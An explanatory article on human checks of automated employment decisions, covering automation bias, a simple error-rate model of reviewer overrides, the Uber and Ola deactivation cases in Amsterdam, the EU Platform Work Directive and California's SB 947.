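# Human checks on AI analyses before employment decisions: design, cost and effectiveness

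## What a human check on an AI employment analysis is

A human check is a step at which a named person must examine software's output before it can affect a decision about someone's job. Employers use such software to score job applications, rank candidates, measure workers' output and flag workers whose attendance or performance looks poor. Statutes tend to call it an automated decision system. The shorter term "tool" covers both machine-learning models and fixed formulas in spreadsheets. The step is called a checkpoint, and the person who carries it out, typically a recruiter, line manager or HR specialist, is the reviewer. An override is a reviewer's departure from the tool's recommendation. Most disputes concern adverse decisions, which harm the person they are about, such as rejections, warnings and dismissals.

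Adding a person does not by itself improve decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, calls oversight "meaningful" only where it improves the quality of decisions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes Poland among its cautionary cases. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish public employment offices used a tool that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the authority to override the tool, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A check that exists on paper but could not realistically change the outcome is called a symbolic review.

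### One case, from time clock to warning

In an invented example, an AI tool scores a warehouse worker on output and attendance. The rota lists 20 shifts for her over four weeks, but the time clock recorded only 14, so her attendance figure is 70. Her handheld scanner recorded 96 items picked per hour against a target of 100, so her output figure is 96. The tool weights output at 60% and attendance at 40%, which gives her a score of 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 70 = 85.6. It flags her because her score is below 88. An HR specialist reviews the flag, and the shift manager then decides whether to issue a written warning.

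The six missing shifts were approved medical leave. The leave was recorded in a separate system, and the record never reached the tool. Excluding those shifts, her attendance is 14 out of 14, her score is 97.6 and there is no flag.

What the reviewer looks at largely determines whether she finds the mistake. If her screen shows 85.6 and a red marker, the arithmetic is correct and she has nothing to object to. She will find the mistake only if she opens the leave record or asks the worker. Corroboration means confirming an output in this way, against the data behind it or other evidence such as a personnel file or a witness's account. The manager also sees the flag, but he may not check it, since the label "reviewed by HR" gives him less reason to look for himself. Somebody also chose the 60/40 weights and the cut-off of 88 long before either of them saw the case. The EDPS argues that a recommendation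 often rests on a series of intermediate steps the system has already taken, so a person who merely accepts the result has in effect let the system decide.

### Where a checkpoint can sit

An employer can have a reviewer check every output, including scores the tool did not flag. This takes more staff time as the tool scores more people.

Many employers will prefer to review only adverse outputs. There are usually few of these in discipline, but in hiring they may be nearly all of the outputs. With 1,000 applicants and 50 interview places, for example, 950 outputs are rejections. A reviewer who checks only adverse outputs will also miss any worker the tool should have flagged but didn't.

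Checking a sample of outputs costs even less. It protects only the people in the sample, but it is a good way to estimate how often the tool is wrong. If the true error rate is 10%, a careful review of 200 randomly chosen outputs will usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of that rate.

The employer can also review a decision on request after it has been made. Under UK data protection law, candidates must be able to contest a fully automated decision and ask for a human to review it, as the law firm Blake Morgan explains in *When the computer says no*. By then the harm has already happened, and a review helps only people who know that a tool was involved and are willing to complain. Courts and legislatures have their own tests for an adequate review, as the Uber and Ola litigation and California's rules illustrate.

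The designer of a check also chooses what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, use a common distinction between a human in the loop, who takes part in every decision, and a human on the loop, who supervises and intervenes only as needed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In the warehouse, an HR specialist in the loop must approve each warning before it goes out, so no warnings go out if she is off sick. If she is on the loop, the system sends warnings automatically while she watches a dashboard, so when she is off sick they all go out, including the one about medical leave.

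Validating the tool is a separate task from either role. Checking a decision means asking whether a flag fits one worker's record, while validation measures how often the flags are right across many workers and whether the mistakes fall more heavily on some groups. A reviewer could correct the medical-leave case and still not know that the tool penalises everyone who takes medical leave, particularly if colleagues handle the other files. The EDPS warns that faith in human reviewers can discourage proper validation, because organisations assume that someone will catch the defects later. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The providers had relied on doctors to notice, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

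### Automation bias

Reviewers also tend to accept a tool's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves, which is called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) uses a formal definition from earlier research on automation that describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and that distinguishes two kinds of error.

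A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a problem that the tool also missed. For example, if a worker clocks in for an absent friend and the tool gives both of them clean scores, a supervisor who used to walk the floor but now works from the list of flags does not notice the empty station. A commission error is following the tool when it is wrong, such as by signing off a warning given for medical leave. In a 2023 experiment cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

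Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave 260 people online a simulated hiring pre-selection task, with applicant scores that seemed to come from an algorithm and that participants could edit. Some participants received biased recommendations, and about 60% of them did not report noticing the bias even when asked directly. Yet as a group they changed more scores than the participants who received unbiased recommendations, so the 60% does not measure how many errors got through. People can correct a score that looks off without recognising the pattern behind it, and presumably they can also notice a pattern but leave individual scores unchanged.

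Reviewers can also rely on a tool too little, when relying on it more would give better results. Researchers call this disuse. An employer that trains reviewers to be suspicious of the tool may reduce automation bias but cause disuse, so judging a check takes more than one number.

### When a check reduces the number of errors

A first calculation needs only three quantities. The tool's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The wrongful override rate, w, is the share of the tool's correct outputs that reviewers change for the worse. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) takes a similar approach using signal detection theory, in which c corresponds to the hit rate and w to the false alarm rate.

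Out of N outputs, e × N are wrong before anyone looks. Reviewers fix c × e × N of them. They also spoil w × (1 − e) × N outputs that were right. The check therefore reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e).

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 30% of the wrong outputs and wrongly override 5% of the correct ones. They fix 30 errors but create 45, so the total rises from 100 to 115. This happens because the 5% applies to 900 outputs, while the 30% applies to only 100. At the same rate of wrongful overrides, reviewers would have to catch more than 45% of the wrong outputs for the check to reduce the number of errors.

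The result depends heavily on how good the tool is. The table uses the same invented reviewers (c = 30%, w = 5%) and the same number of outputs (1,000), and changes only the tool.

| Tool's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Created | Errors after review | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 | 20% |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 | 45% |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 95% |
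| 2% | 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 | Out of reach |

In the last row, reviewers would do net damage even if they caught every error, because they would correct only 20 errors and introduce 49. Reviewers therefore need to be more restrained about overriding a more accurate tool.

Where the check is placed also affects how many errors remain. Suppose the tool with 100 errors in 1,000 outputs flags 160 workers, 60 of them wrongly, and misses 40 it should have flagged. Reviewers who look only at the flags can't catch the 40 missed cases, but with the same c and w as before, they fix 18 errors and wrongly cancel 5 correct flags, so total errors fall from 100 to 87. The same reviewers added errors when they checked every output. They reduce errors here because errors are far more common among the flags.

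These calculations treat every output as either right or wrong and every error as equally serious. Some errors do more harm than others, so the count alone does not show whether a check helps. If the 30 errors that reviewers fix are undeserved dismissals and the 45 they create are workers who escape a deserved reminder about punctuality, most people would prefer the 115 errors with the check to the 100 without it. If the 30 fixed errors are missed reminders and the 45 new ones are undeserved dismissals, the check is worse than the count suggests. It is also often hard to tell whether an output in employment was wrong, since an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. This is one reason much of the evidence on c and w comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors.

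### How common the tools and the reviews are

There are many figures on how widely these tools are used, but they are hard to compare. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers and found that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The definition includes shift-scheduling and time-recording software, with or without AI, and the OECD attributes the high totals to that breadth. Tools that sanction poor performance, which are the closest to the warehouse case, had an adoption rate of 14% across the six countries.

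Surveys of workers give lower numbers. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), draws on an EU-wide survey in which 24% of workers had their schedules allocated by algorithm. In *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, 10% of workers say that a computer program determines when they work "to a large or some extent". The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), lists estimates of algorithmic management from 14.5% of firms to 51.3% of workers, and notes that the surveys differ in whom they count and how they word the question.

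A December 2025 survey of American HR departments by SHRM, the professional association for HR staff, found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI in the HR function and 27% used it in recruiting. The respondents came from SHRM's own research panel, the data are unweighted, and the report gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. More than half (56%) said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments, so probably few could quantify e.

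Evidence on human review is much thinner, and most of it comes from companies that sell résumé services. Resume Builder's *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in Hiring in 2025* reports an October 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants automatically at all stages, another 50% did so only at the initial résumé screening, and 29% kept human oversight of every rejection. The survey has been cited for opposite conclusions. SHRM's *AI Hiring* says that 71% let AI reject candidates without human oversight. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, cites the survey for the statement that only 21% do, and the University of Washington press release announcing that paper quotes a researcher as saying that 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools don't reject applicants without human review. SHRM's figure is fairer, because the 80% figure ignores the companies that reject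 automatically only at résumé screening, where most applicants drop out. A 2025 Resume.org survey, reported by HR Dive, similarly found that 26% of companies that use AI in hiring require human oversight for every rejection.

Two surveys from early 2026 gave very different results, although each covered 1,000 Americans involved in hiring and both used the polling platform Pollfish. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% said that AI automatically rejects candidates before any human review. In a Resume Genius survey reported in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026), 19% said that AI screens out some candidates using rules set by humans, and 6% said that it can advance or reject them with limited human review. Another 32% said that humans make all final decisions. Wording may account for much of the difference. If software rejects applicants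 who lack a driving licence, for example, one respondent could call that an automatic rejection and another could call it a rule set by humans.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), used more than a questionnaire to gather evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most described their tools as decision support only, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), but the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered to take part and the exercise was not an audit, so its findings cannot be used to estimate a national percentage. They do give a reason to doubt the survey answers, since a manager who sincerely believes that a person reviews every rejection may be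 wrong.

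## The Uber and Ola drivers: when a court found the human check symbolic

Uber told the courts in Amsterdam that two employees had reviewed each fraud flag before the company permanently closed a driver's account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that, for three of the four drivers who had sued, Uber had not shown this review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Drivers' unions had brought the case for them in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. One of the four had driven in Lisbon and the others in the UK.

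### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can make such decisions in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, but must then let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human look at it. Many jurisdictions outside the EU have since proposed or passed similar restrictions, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

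As Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities treat a decision as fully automated unless a person with the authority and competence to change it has intervened in a meaningful way. A literal reading of "solely" would instead let a company avoid the rule by paying somebody to click "approve". A reviewer who would have approved whatever the tool produced has no effect on the outcome, so the tool alone has determined it.

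*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is still unclear how much human involvement is enough. A process may count as automated even if a person makes the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. An employer that buys candidate scores from a vendor could face the same argument.

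### The rulings of early 2021

Uber's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to drivers' data. The alleged offences included irregular trips and installing software to manipulate the driver app. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that Uber deactivated an account only when two members of its Operational Risk team agreed. Under internal protocols, these reviewers had to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming fraud, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The law firm De Clercq reports that Uber also described a thorough investigation by a specialised team.

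On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and found meaningful human involvement. Procedure played a part in the result, because Uber's description of its risk team had gone largely unchallenged and, as EU Law Analysis (2021) points out, a Dutch civil court can treat uncontested statements as established. UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021) reports that the same court ruled that day on Ola, another ride-hailing company, and ordered it to be more open about the data behind its suspensions and wage penalties.

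These rulings are easy to confuse with a default judgment against Uber from a few weeks earlier, which ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) dates to 24 February 2021. Uber did not appear, and later said it had only just learned of the case because the drivers' lawyers had not followed the proper procedure. The court declared that Uber had dismissed six drivers by solely automated means. It annulled the decisions and gave Uber a week to reactivate the accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

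Within a few weeks, the same court reached opposite conclusions about Uber's reviews. Uber was absent in February and the drivers did little to challenge its account in March, so both rulings are weak evidence of what the reviewers did.

### What Uber could not show on appeal

The Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments on 4 April 2023. One concerned the deactivations, another Uber's ride matching, pricing and ratings, and the third Ola. In the deactivation judgment (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796), the court reversed the finding of meaningful human involvement for drivers 1, 2 and 4.

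The table combines the guidelines' requirements with accounts of Uber's evidence from BDK Advokati and WageIndicator's *April 2023*, and turns each point into a question about a checkpoint.

| Point at issue | Uber's evidence for drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Question for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examined | Protocols required staff to consider facts beyond the flag, but Uber did not explain how their work had influenced these decisions | What did the reviewer open in this case besides the flag, and what did she conclude from it? |
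| The driver's side | No sign of any contact before the decision, and messages that lacked details of the alleged fraud | Does the person know the allegation, and can they answer it before the decision takes effect? |
| Competence | Uber called the team specialised | What does the reviewer know that would help her recognise a false flag? |
| Authority | Two employees had to agree, so on paper either could block a deactivation | Can the reviewer cancel a flag without asking anyone, and would doing so count against her? |
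| Effect on outcomes | No examples or figures for cases in which a conversation with the driver settled the matter | How often has a review changed the result, and in what kinds of case? |

Driver 3 lost on this point. Uber had told him what he was accused of and interviewed him before deactivating his account, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible. Uber described the same general procedure for the other Uber drivers, so the interview seems to have made most of the difference. The court did not find that the accusation against him was true.

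Under the rule that two people must agree, a second reviewer adds little if she sees only what the first one saw. Suppose a closed road forces a driver into a long detour and the software flags the trip as an attempt to inflate the fare. Both reviewers see the same odd route on the map, but nothing in the flag shows that the road was closed. They could learn that from the driver or from traffic records.

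Much of Uber's difficulty was in proving human involvement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. The drivers could not see into the risk team's office in Kraków, so the court looked to Uber for an explanation. A written protocol shows only what reviewers should do, so an employer defending a particular dismissal will also need a record of what the reviewer examined in that case, whom she spoke to and why she agreed with the tool.

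The number of overrides is also useful evidence, but only of whether reviewers influence decisions. In the earlier calculation, the hypothetical reviewers who added errors changed 75 of 1,000 outputs. Their review would be hard to call symbolic, so a check can satisfy a court that a human took part and still make decisions worse.

### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

The deactivated drivers also wanted to know why the software had flagged them. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to information about the existence of automated decisions and the logic behind them. The Court of Appeal interpreted this right as limited to solely automated decisions. Uber's obligation to explain the software to the drivers therefore depended on whether its reviewers had played a meaningful part in the decisions.

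Uber argued that its anti-fraud methods were trade secrets, and that fraudsters could use the information to get around its controls and competitors could exploit it. The court replied that the GDPR's exception applies to the right to a copy of one's personal data, not to information about automated decision-making. It also rejected the argument on its merits for both Uber and Ola. Dutch law allows a company to refuse a request when refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect others' rights. Metikoš explains that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could give partial information and still protect their secrets.

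The court wanted the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weights at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. This is much less than disclosing the source code. In the warehouse example, it would mean telling the worker that attendance counts for 40% of her score and that the system recorded 14 of her 20 shifts. She would probably see at once that her medical leave was missing.

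The companies had also disputed which processes counted as automated decisions. The District Court had agreed with Uber that automatic ride matching did not affect drivers significantly. The Court of Appeal took a much broader view. The processes it treated as automated decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud probability scores (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

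Under the court's narrow reading of Article 15, driver 3 lost his claim to information about the software because a human had taken part in his case. Metikoš criticises this because a tool can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, an employer that improves its human check may have to explain less to the worker, although an explanation would help the worker find errors that the reviewer missed.

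Uber did not give the drivers what the court had ordered. On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that it owed two of them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, with no upper limit. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the claim, Uber had supplied more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors the software used, and had again argued that the decisions were not automated. The judge rejected this argument and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) gives the same penalty figures. There does not seem to be a published ruling on any appeal against the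 penalty.

### Suspensions that came before any review

A much larger sanction followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The French data protection authority, CNIL, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the case concerned temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator found that no human had taken part in these decisions. In the Court of Appeal case, Uber did have human reviewers but could not show that they had influenced the decisions.

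Uber disputes the finding and is appealing. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many drivers lost income before anyone looked at their case.

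The dispute shows a weakness in how companies use human checks, which is that the review often comes after the suspension has taken effect. If the software suspends a driver and a reviewer clears him ten days later, he has still lost ten days' income. An employer that suspends staff automatically while HR investigates has the same problem, especially if the suspension is unpaid.

In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch regulator called for meaningful review by people who have real authority to overrule the algorithm and who use it when warranted, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed recasting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The drivers' group WIE International has filed a collective action seeking to apply the current Article 22 to Uber's automated pay and ride allocation,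 according to the Dutch judiciary's register, Rechtspraak.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets more specific rules for people who find work through apps, including those outside taxis and food delivery. According to Matheson's *The Gig Is Up* (2024), it covers services that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, operate at least partly through electronic means such as an app, and use automated monitoring or decision-making. An ordinary employer that screens job applications with software would usually fall outside it.

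Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend (even temporarily) or terminate a worker's account, and any other equally harmful decision. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing this job. Platforms must evaluate at least every two years how individual decisions made or supported by their systems affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives.

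Article 11 requires written reasons no later than the day a suspension or termination takes effect. The worker can discuss the facts with a designated contact person and request a review, to which the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Messages as vague as those Uber sent to drivers 1, 2 and 4 would be hard to reconcile with these rules. However, the directive does not specify how much a person must do to "take" a decision, so a platform could still have an employee confirm each flag in a few seconds and call the result a human decision. The Amsterdam court's reasoning would count against this practice, but national courts have not yet settled the point under the new rules.

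Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found in late November that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. In most of the EU, drivers who want to challenge an automated deactivation will therefore still have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

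In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026), Szabová expects the main provisions to start in Czechia on 1 January 2027. The trade union researcher Silvia Rainone sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the new law to reduce protections in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The Commission can open infringement proceedings against late states and eventually ask the Court of Justice to fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing the whistleblower directive.

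## California's rules on discipline and dismissal: a check that requires evidence

The Platform Work Directive does not specify how much a person must do to "take" a decision. For ordinary employees, California's SB 947, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, requires the person to have evidence. An employer that relies mainly on a tool to discipline or dismiss someone may not use the result unless a human corroborates it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

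The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that materially affects people. Its exclusions include calculators, databases, and identity and access management tools. The warehouse score in the earlier example is only a weighted average, but it would probably count as data analytics. An article in the National Law Review lists attendance analytics and productivity scores among the tools that could qualify. The law applies to public and private employers. It does not cover independent contractors, and its review duty does not cover hiring.

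### What the reviewer has to do

An employer may not rely "solely" on a tool when disciplining or dismissing an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the tool, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the tool is a lesser factor, the law requires neither a review nor a notice.

The reviewer can corroborate the output with the data behind it or other relevant information. The statute's examples are supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer can still discipline the employee on other evidence.

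The reviewer's conclusion binds the employer, so even a junior reviewer can block the use of a flag. But the law sets no standard for reviewers' training and, unlike the Platform Work Directive, does not expressly protect a reviewer who refuses to confirm a flag. The statute also does not explicitly require the review to happen before the employer uses the output, but this order follows from the ban on using uncorroborated output and from the notice to the employee, which must state that a human has already corroborated the output.

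### The worker on medical leave

Another article in the National Law Review illustrates the rule with a tool that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absenteeism. The reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that he is on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag.

The warehouse worker with the score of 85.6 is in the same position. Suppose that she works in California and that her manager has nothing else against her, so a written warning would rest primarily on the score. A careful review would go like this:

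| The reviewer opens | She finds | She records |
|---|---|---|
| The score and its parts | Output 96, attendance 70, total 85.6 against a cut-off of 88 | Attendance is the only reason for the flag |
| The rota and the time clock | 14 clock-ins for 20 shifts | The dates of the six missing shifts |
| The leave system | Approved medical leave on all six dates | Who approved the leave, and for which dates |
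| The personnel file | No other attendance problem | The output is incomplete and she could not corroborate it, so there is no warning |

She should also report that leave records are not reaching the tool, since it will be flagging other people for the same reason.

The case is harder if the approved leave covers only one of the six shifts. Her attendance is then 14 out of 19, and her corrected score of 87.1 is still below the cut-off. The original 85.6 was inaccurate, so the employer cannot use it. But the time clock still shows five unexplained absences, and a plain attendance database is not an automated decision system under the law. The employer could ask her about those absences and base a warning on them directly. It might also run the tool again with the right data, which the statute neither permits nor forbids.

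### Corroboration from the tool's own data

Until an amendment on 21 August 2026, the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. In June, the Assembly Judiciary Committee concluded in its analysis that an employer would need at least one piece of evidence beyond the tool's output. Under the final wording, the data used to produce the output may be enough. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) collects the bill's versions and the legislature's analyses of them.

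At the warehouse, a reviewer who opens only the time clock would find the same 14 clock-ins as the tool. She could honestly report that the data support the flag, but she would only have compared the tool's data with itself. The employer might still be breaking the law, because SB 947 separately forbids using a tool to violate employment law, and disciplining someone for protected leave may do that, but this ban doesn't help the reviewer find the leave.

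The stricter version also had a drawback. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that many employers use monitoring tools because supervisors cannot watch everyone. Under a duty to find independent evidence, an employer would have to drop even a correct flag if nobody else had seen the problem. In terms of the earlier calculation, a strict rule raises both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate.

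Suppose 20 of 100 flags are wrong. Under the strict rule, reviewers might cancel 18 of the wrong flags but also 24 of the 80 correct ones for lack of other evidence, leaving 26 errors. Under the looser rule, they might cancel 6 wrong flags and 2 correct ones, leaving 16 errors. The looser rule produces fewer errors, but 14 people receive undeserved discipline instead of 2, which is the worse outcome if the discipline is dismissal.

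An employer can avoid much of this trade-off by having the reviewer check at least one source that the tool did not use and that could show an innocent explanation. For an attendance flag, that means the leave records. If they show no such explanation, the reviewer can uphold the flag based on the time-clock data, so correct flags are not rejected just because there were no witnesses.

### What counts as relying "primarily"

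SB 947 does not define "primarily", and the National Law Review predicts litigation over the term. The law firm Fisher Phillips pointed out the same problem in the 2025 bill, which gave no clear guidance on how to distinguish "solely" from "primarily".

The ban on relying solely on a tool may apply to few cases. In its analysis, the Judiciary Committee reasoned that somebody will always interpret a tool's output unless the tool can fire people automatically, and found it hard to imagine a supervisor ignoring their own experience of the employee. That is optimistic, given the research on automation bias. A manager with 200 staff may also have little experience of the person the tool has flagged.

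"Primarily" can be read in at least two ways. Suppose a low score prompts a manager to check a worker's record, where he finds two customer complaints and a missed safety course, and he issues a warning. If the test is whether he would have acted without the score, he relied primarily on the tool, because he would never have checked the record otherwise. If the test is which evidence influenced him most, he may not have relied primarily on the tool. A lawsuit over Meta's 2026 layoffs also depends on how far software shaped decisions that the company attributes to people.

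Employers have an incentive to describe the tool as one factor among several, since this frees them from the duties to review and notify. But once someone shows that the employer used a tool for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the tool or that it followed the rules. Both defences require a record of the other evidence, so employers have good reason to keep one even though the law doesn't explicitly require it.

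This provision contains a drafting error. It applies when a tool was used for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", although legislators had removed deactivations from the review duty and the law refers to terminations elsewhere. An employer defending a dismissal might therefore argue that the burden never shifted.

### What the worker learns, and who enforces the law

An employer that relied primarily on a tool must give the employee a separate notice in plain language when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the tool, that a human corroborated the output and that retaliation is illegal, and it must tell the employee whom to contact. The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. The number of shifts recorded could reveal the missing leave, but a description such as "attendance and productivity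 records" would be too vague.

She learns this only after the employer has decided. SB 947 does not require the employer to hear her side first, and it creates no internal appeal. In the Amsterdam case, the interview before deactivation made Uber's human review of driver 3 plausible. A Californian employer that asked the worker about her absences before deciding would do more than the law requires, and would probably find the medical leave sooner than by searching its files.

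The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Employees cannot sue under SB 947 itself, but the National Law Review notes that some may try through the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers pursue penalties for breaches of the Labor Code. The Commissioner's office expected up to 4,000 complaints a year and put the cost of investigating 285 additional cases at $5.1 million, or about $18,000 each. It made these estimates while the bill still covered contractors, so there may be fewer complaints, but the office is unlikely to investigate most of them.

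### Why Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill

SB 947 replaced SB 7, a bill by the same author, Senator Jerry McNerney, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. HR Dive reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. He also opposed the bill's limits on customer ratings, because he thought the ratings could help employers reward good staff, and he wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked. He signed SB 947 three months before those regulations were due to apply to automated decisions.

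The table compares the enrolled text of SB 7, from LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), with two versions of its successor.

| Provision | SB 7 | SB 947 in July 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to workers before a tool is used | At least 30 days | None | None |
| Notice to job applicants | Yes | None | None |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Reviewer's task under primary reliance | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, possibly from the tool's own data |
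| Output the reviewer cannot corroborate | No specific ban | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Worker's data on request | Copy of the past 12 months | Copy of the past 12 months | Description |

SB 7 would originally have required employers to tell job applicants about a tool, but the legislature removed that requirement when it narrowed the bill. The bill's human review applied only to discipline, termination and deactivation, so applicants never had a right to it. On dismissals, SB 947 is stronger than SB 7 in one respect, because it forbids employers from using output that fails the check.

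The narrowing also left out cases that McNerney had used to argue for the bill. The final law does not cover algorithmic pay, which affects nurses whose pay is set by an app, or independent contractors, such as an Uber Eats driver suspended after a facial recognition check. His third example was Mr Diallo, a Los Angeles software developer. Diallo's manager had been laid off and had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new system, so the software marked him as a former employee, cut off his access and sent orders to escort him out. His managers could not stop it, and he lost three weeks' pay before they found the cause. The law might not apply even to his case, because it excludes access management tools and he may have been a contractor.

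### The arguments for and against

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, argued that employers could keep the efficiency of these tools while a human prevented abuse and mistakes. It cited a 2025 Resume Builder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions about their staff, such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers let AI make final decisions without human input. Like Resume Builder's hiring survey, this one is weak evidence of how many workers are affected.

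Employers' groups predicted high compliance costs and lawsuits over small missteps. The California Manufacturers & Technology Association, which opposed an early version, argued that checking one decision is easy, but that a manufacturer with thousands of workers gets a steady stream of routine attendance and productivity flags. HR, it said, would have to repeat work the software had already done.

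The association is right that the work grows with the number of flags. But a single fault, such as the missing leave records, does the most damage when flags are routine, and repeating the software's analysis with the same data will not reveal it. Local governments objected that their union agreements already let staff appeal. SB 947 allows such agreements to replace its rules, but only if they explicitly waive the law and protect workers from algorithmic management.

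### The privacy regulations and their three-part test

California's privacy regulations instead set requirements for the person who decides. They apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, and their rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike SB 947's review duty, they cover hiring, as well as pay, work allocation, demotion, suspension and termination. A business that automates such decisions must notify people beforehand and respond to requests for information. It must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer or meets certain other conditions.

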